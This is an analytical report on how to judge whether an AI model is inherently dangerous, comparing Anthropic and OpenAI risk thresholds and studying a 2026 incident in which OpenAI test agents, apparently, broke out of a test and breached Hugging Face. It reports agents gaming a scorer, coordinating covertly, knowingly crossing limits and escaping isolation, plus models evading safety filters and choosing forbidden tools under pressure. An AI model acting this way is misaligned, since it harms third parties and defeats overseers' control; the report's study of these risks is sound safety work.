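Under the capability criterion, the shared model is inherently dangerous if its skill is easy to elicit and makes mass harm materially easier. Anyone who had the parameters without the filters could easily elicit the cyber skill. The case that this skill makes mass harm materially easier is fairly strong but incomplete. Mythos Preview had already found previously unknown flaws in software that much of the world uses, and Mythos 5.1 is better at turning flaws into attacks than any earlier Anthropic model. But nobody has shown that it can defeat a well-defended network, and Anthropic says it has not yet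 seen the model develop new kinds of attack.

If the criterion applies to products instead, Fable 5.1 is no more dangerous in cyber than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 offers the full cyber skill, but only to people Anthropic has vetted, so most attackers can't easily elicit it either.

Under the behaviour criterion, probably neither product is inherently dangerous. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour and was somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, it got around safety filters or broken permission checks, always while trying to complete a user's task. A strict judge might call this a dangerous propensity, but the same judgement would apply to Fable, because both products use the same model.

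Behaviour also varies with the product. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests without any standing instructions from the company, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. These tests left out the additional filters, so the difference came from about a page of text placed before the user's message. Anyone who judges danger by behaviour therefore also has to decide which system to test.

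The context criterion fits Anthropic's decisions best. A water company that uses Mythos 5.1 to check its own software becomes safer, while a gang with the same access would be a serious threat, so Anthropic vets users. But it vets them because of what this model can do, and it doesn't vet people who want a model to write poetry.

### Model or product

The best argument for judging the product is that people use, buy and regulate products. Nobody outside Anthropic normally encounters the bare model. A stranger who asks Fable 5.1 for help with an attack gets, at most, what Opus 4.8 would give, and can't switch off the filter because it runs on Anthropic's side. Calling both products inherently dangerous would also hide that one of them gives a stranger far less help with an attack, which is what a customer or an inspector most needs to know.

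However, a thief who copied the model's parameters would get its full cyber skill without the filters, whether the copy came from a computer running Fable or one running Mythos. Anthropic could also make the product more dangerous by loosening the filters without changing the model, so the product's safety is not a fixed property of the AI. With Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic decided to let the public search source code for flaws, and it blocks that kind of work less often than it did with Fable 5.

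Anthropic follows the second line of reasoning in its own tests. It ran its cyber evaluations on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off and called the skill of the underlying model "most relevant to our risk assessment". It also protects the model's parameters against theft, which would be pointless if the danger were only in the products.

The argument about the model is stronger on whether the danger is "inherent", because the skill is in the parameters and the filters are separate. Fable 5.1 is like the sealed drum of poison from the start of this report. The argument about the product is stronger on whether the public should be able to use Fable. Someone could call the shared model inherently dangerous in cyber and still think Anthropic was right to release it with filters.

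This conclusion depends on the model being closed. If the model were open-weight, every user could have the equivalent of Mythos, so there would be no separate product to judge.

### Thresholds based on skill

Developers already classify models by skill, whether or not they call those models inherently dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two main levels, High and Critical, which apply separately to fields such as biology and cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reserves the Critical level in cyber for a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing the individual steps. A model can reach this level without any tendency to attack anyone.

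OpenAI has treated models as High because it could not rule that level out, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in biology. It later took the same approach to the higher level, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber skills in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more tests, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first model it had placed at that level.

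Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Reaching the Critical level meant that OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards during development and again before release, but it did not amount to a ban. The safeguards may also stop some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

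Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In the September version, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Both thresholds are defined by a kind of user and a kind of harm, much as Musheno recommends.

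In April, CB-2 was worded differently and covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive. The company had meant something much more demanding and said it would probably revise the text. A developer that sets its own threshold can therefore change which models cross it by rewording it. In the same document, though, Anthropic said it measured this help against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. This baseline keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed.

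Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. Its summary states this as a judgement, but the detailed section says only that the skills "may" cross the threshold. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22, and it passed the company's mark for notable skill on two long virology tasks. When biology experts rated its help with dangerous scenarios from 0 to 4, the median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Chemistry experts disagreed more, and one gave it 0. Most of these results came from a version that wasn't trained to refuse, so they measured the model's skill but not whether it would refuse to help.

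Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It found the model poor at producing new ideas, weak in strategic judgement and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The laboratory trial with novices is a reason not to treat high virology scores as proof that beginners could build a weapon. Anthropic still restricted some advanced biology, as it had for Mythos 5.

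Crossing a threshold has not determined whether the public can use a model. Mythos 5.1 is at or near CB-1, and anyone can use it as Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview stayed restricted, even though Anthropic stated that its scaling policy, which contains these thresholds, did not require that. In cyber, Mythos 5.1 is still in the lower of the company's two tiers, which covers models that need human input to complete large operations, but Anthropic added extra filters anyway. Developers use such thresholds to decide when to add protection, but deciding whether the protected product is safe enough to use takes a further judgement, as it did for regulators under the legal thresholds.

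The labels are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems. Anthropic reserves its higher tier for models that run whole operations alone and develop new kinds of attack. Two equally skilled models could therefore get a top label from one company and a lower one from the other.

Much then depends on the safeguards, and outside testers reported in 2026 that these vary widely in strength between models. Contractors could not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, while RAND cheaply removed the safeguards from several open-weight models. Anthropic doesn't expect its own filters to be perfectly robust.

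Axios reports that OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's own tests, summarised in The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models difficult tasks near forbidden decoy systems, Astra kept to its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of comparable tests. Astra behaved better on both measures despite its higher risk rating, but the UK AI Security Institute later found that, with its cyber filters off, it sometimes carried out simulated attacks that nobody had requested.

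## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: skill and behaviour together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out an attack outside a simulation. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. The case tests the capability criterion where it looks weakest, because no user had asked for the attack.

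OpenAI published its account on 26 August as a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them computing credits but did not pay them.

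### From an impossible test to a real company

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. From 7 July its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The company had left its usual cyber filters off to measure the models' full skill. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which OpenAI hadn't intended.

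On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which breached the company's systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

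Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced the link on 21 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

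Many agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues infer that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30. These proportions are rough because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts and had little time to check its work.

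The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check their method, so they could have submitted the text days earlier and received full marks.

### No malice, but not ignorance either

The August findings support only part of what Fortune (2026) reported in July. Fortune said the agents might not even have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues list no wish to hurt Hugging Face among the agents' motives, but the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting a person, and none tried.

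The behaviour criterion fits the research model much better if it is based on propensity rather than hostile values. A test for hostile values would probably miss the model, whose agents were trying to pass a test and help one another, sometimes even when this lowered their own scores. Developers train for persistence and cooperation because both are useful. But the agents also tended to carry on past limits they had recognised. OpenAI found that agents had probed off-limits systems increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

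However, the tendency depended heavily on the situation. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Critics of the capability criterion object that a skill is hardly inherent if it appears only under the right conditions. The same objection applies to a propensity that appears mainly when a task is impossible.

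### Taking away the choice, then the skill

A defender of the behaviour criterion can argue that the danger lay in what the agents chose to do. If they had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, Hugging Face would not have been harmed, however skilled they were. At least one agent did something similar when it worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data, judged this to be wrong and stayed out of the attack. It was a copy of one of the same two models as the other agents, so restraint explains its conduct better than a lack of skill does.

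A defender of the capability criterion can argue that agents with only the skill of gpt-oss would have wasted a lot of computing power and probably never left the test environment, even if they had ignored the same limits. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network in OpenAI's tests. In a small real example that OpenAI describes, an agent on 8 May needed files from the internet for a spreadsheet task and tried to get around the block on its access, but failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly with information that agents had shared.

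Both arguments are correct. The attack needed both the skill and the choice, so neither alone explains the harm, and it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

The attack also depended on its setting, since better isolation would have stopped it and a quicker response might have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

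A model needs skill to carry out an attack like this whether or not someone orders it, but a tendency to attack unasked matters only when no one does. Even if OpenAI had trained the research model to respect every limit, someone who stole its parameters might have retrained it and ordered the same attack. This gives the capability criterion some advantage, even in an incident that began with bad behaviour.

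The incident doesn't show that the research model meets that criterion, since the damage fell far short of mass harm. Unlike the simulations of Claude Mythos, though, it was a break-in at a real company with people defending it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Someone who copied the parameters would therefore also need enough computing power to run hundreds of agents for days, which a criminal organisation might be able to afford but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

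### What the Astra and Sol results measure

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on unrequested attacks in simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did so more than four times as often, but this doesn't mean that it was four times as inclined to attack. A model has to try and then succeed:

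Runs with an attack = runs in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

The invented figures below show two very different ways to get almost the same results.

| Explanation | Model | Runs in which it tries | Tries that succeed | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is only more skilled | Sol | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| | Astra | 40% | 73% | 29% |
| Astra is only more inclined to attack | Sol | 8% | 80% | 6% |
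| | Astra | 36% | 80% | 29% |

OpenAI's tests with decoy systems counted attempts, and Astra behaved better than Sol in them. This hints that greater skill explains much of the difference in the institute's results, but the two organisations used different tests, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

The institute's result shows that Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical cyber level, has some tendency to attack without being asked, but not how often the public version would do so with its filters on. A model may also behave differently in a simulation than it would if it knew that the targets were real.

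### PropensityBench: giving every model the same dangerous tool

One way to measure propensity separately is to make skill irrelevant. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a task and two simulated tools, either of which is supposed to complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do. A model that knows no virology can still choose a forbidden virology tool, so the choice depends on its propensity and very little on its skill.

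The safe tool never works. Each time the model tries it, an error message appears, and the model learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. Up to twelve further messages then increase the pressure. They may bring a deadline closer, warn of financial losses or threaten to replace the model, and they come from increasingly senior people. The model can give up on the task at any stage. The researchers combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tests, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. The score is a simple proportion:

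PropensityScore = scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool ÷ all scenarios

Sehwag and colleagues calculate this for each of the four fields and average the results. Across 12 models, the average was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% under it. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score under pressure, at 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79.0%. When the researchers asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool.

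Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the average, to 64.2%, although the warnings about the tool stayed the same. The score for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A model's measured propensity therefore depends a good deal on how the choice is described, much as its measured skill can depend on how a question is worded.

The behaviour in PropensityBench closely resembles that in ExploitGym. In both, the permitted route fails, a forbidden one seems to offer a way forward, and the model recognises the limit before crossing it. PropensityBench thus captured an important part of the July behaviour in advance, though with older models and simulated tools.

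Part of the increase under pressure may come from the model having more chances to choose the harmful tool, because a full run allows up to 156 turns, compared with 12 before the first pressure message. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that real tools in an isolated environment would be more realistic, and that pressure that adapts to the model's replies could reveal its propensity even more effectively.

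They also report almost no relationship between general ability and propensity, with a correlation of about 0.10. With only 12 models, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

The individual PropensityBench scores are more useful for defining an inherently dangerous AI. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, used the harmful tool in 75.2% of scenarios under pressure, about seven times as often as o3, but it is almost certainly much worse than o3 at breaking into a network. Ranking models by propensity alone would rate the small model as far more dangerous. This is the same mistake as worrying only about the incompetent hostile system from the start of this report, which would also score high on PropensityBench.

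PropensityBench also makes the choice easier to see than it often is in practice, because it gives every model a labelled tool, whereas the agents in July had to discover the forbidden routes themselves. In the real world, a weak model may behave well because it never notices an opportunity to behave badly. As it becomes more skilled, it will find more of these opportunities, even if its underlying tendency stays the same.

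### Danger before public release

METR argued in 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. Someone could steal the parameters, employees could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer's intentions during internal work. Tests just before release come too late for these dangers, so METR wanted companies to test earlier in development, improve their security and tell outsiders more about what they were building. The attack on Hugging Face closely fits the third danger.

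The attack also counts against the claim that danger depends on deployment, at least if "deployment" means release to the public. The main model had no customers and its developer had no plans to seek any, so even perfect checks on released products would not have covered it. The review in the 2026 US order might not have covered it either, because that review happens before a developer shares a model with trusted partners.

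A defender of the context criterion can reply that testing a model is also using it in a particular setting, and that this setting was unusually risky. OpenAI had switched off its filters and launched a huge number of agents, many of them with impossible tasks and large computing budgets. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the same model would have been safer in public than in the laboratory. This is a good defence of the view that settings matter, but anyone who makes it has to give up the idea that a model is harmless until the public can use it.

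The incident also complicates the comparison with chemicals. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation, a skilled but isolated system is a hazard with almost no exposure. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, but they used their skill to get out. Unlike a drum of poison, a skilled agent can increase others' exposure to it if it is inclined to try. Von Wendt's warning that cutting off access is an insecure way to contain a dangerous AI looks stronger after July than it did in 2022, although the isolation in this case had known weaknesses.

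### One label and two remedies

A safety team might object that calling the research model "inherently dangerous" is little help in deciding what to do. If the problem is skill, the team could restrict who uses the model, protect its parameters or leave dangerous knowledge out of the next one. If the problem is behaviour, it could stop rewarding models for cheating, train them to give up on impossible tasks and monitor their reasoning. Choosing the wrong remedy could leave the danger in place. Vetting customers would not have prevented this attack, because the agents had no customers. Training agents to behave better would also not make the model safe if someone stole its parameters.

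CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, states that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. In response, OpenAI introduced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and is spending more on monitoring models' reasoning. It is also isolating its test environments better and limiting access to the internet and to model parameters. None of these measures removes the models' cyber skills, though OpenAI says it will slow the growth of capabilities when its safeguards can't keep up.

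The objection is a good one against a label that doesn't say why a system is dangerous, but a definition can keep two separate tests and require people to say which one a system has met. Chemical warning signs already use different symbols for flammable and poisonous substances, and a firefighter needs to know which is on the drum. Likewise, an evaluator could call a model dangerous for its cyber skill, its tendency to exceed its instructions, or both. Shevlane and colleagues' two questions, whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it would, outline such a definition.

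Evaluators who test skill and behaviour separately could still miss a dangerous combination of the two. A model that tries to attack in only 5% of runs might pass a test of behaviour, but if 90% of its attempts succeed, it will attack successfully more often than a model that tries in 60% of runs and nearly always fails. Evaluators would therefore also need tests like the AI Security Institute's simulation, which measure both together. The resulting figure is a poor guide to what needs fixing, but it can reveal a danger that neither of the separate tests would catch.
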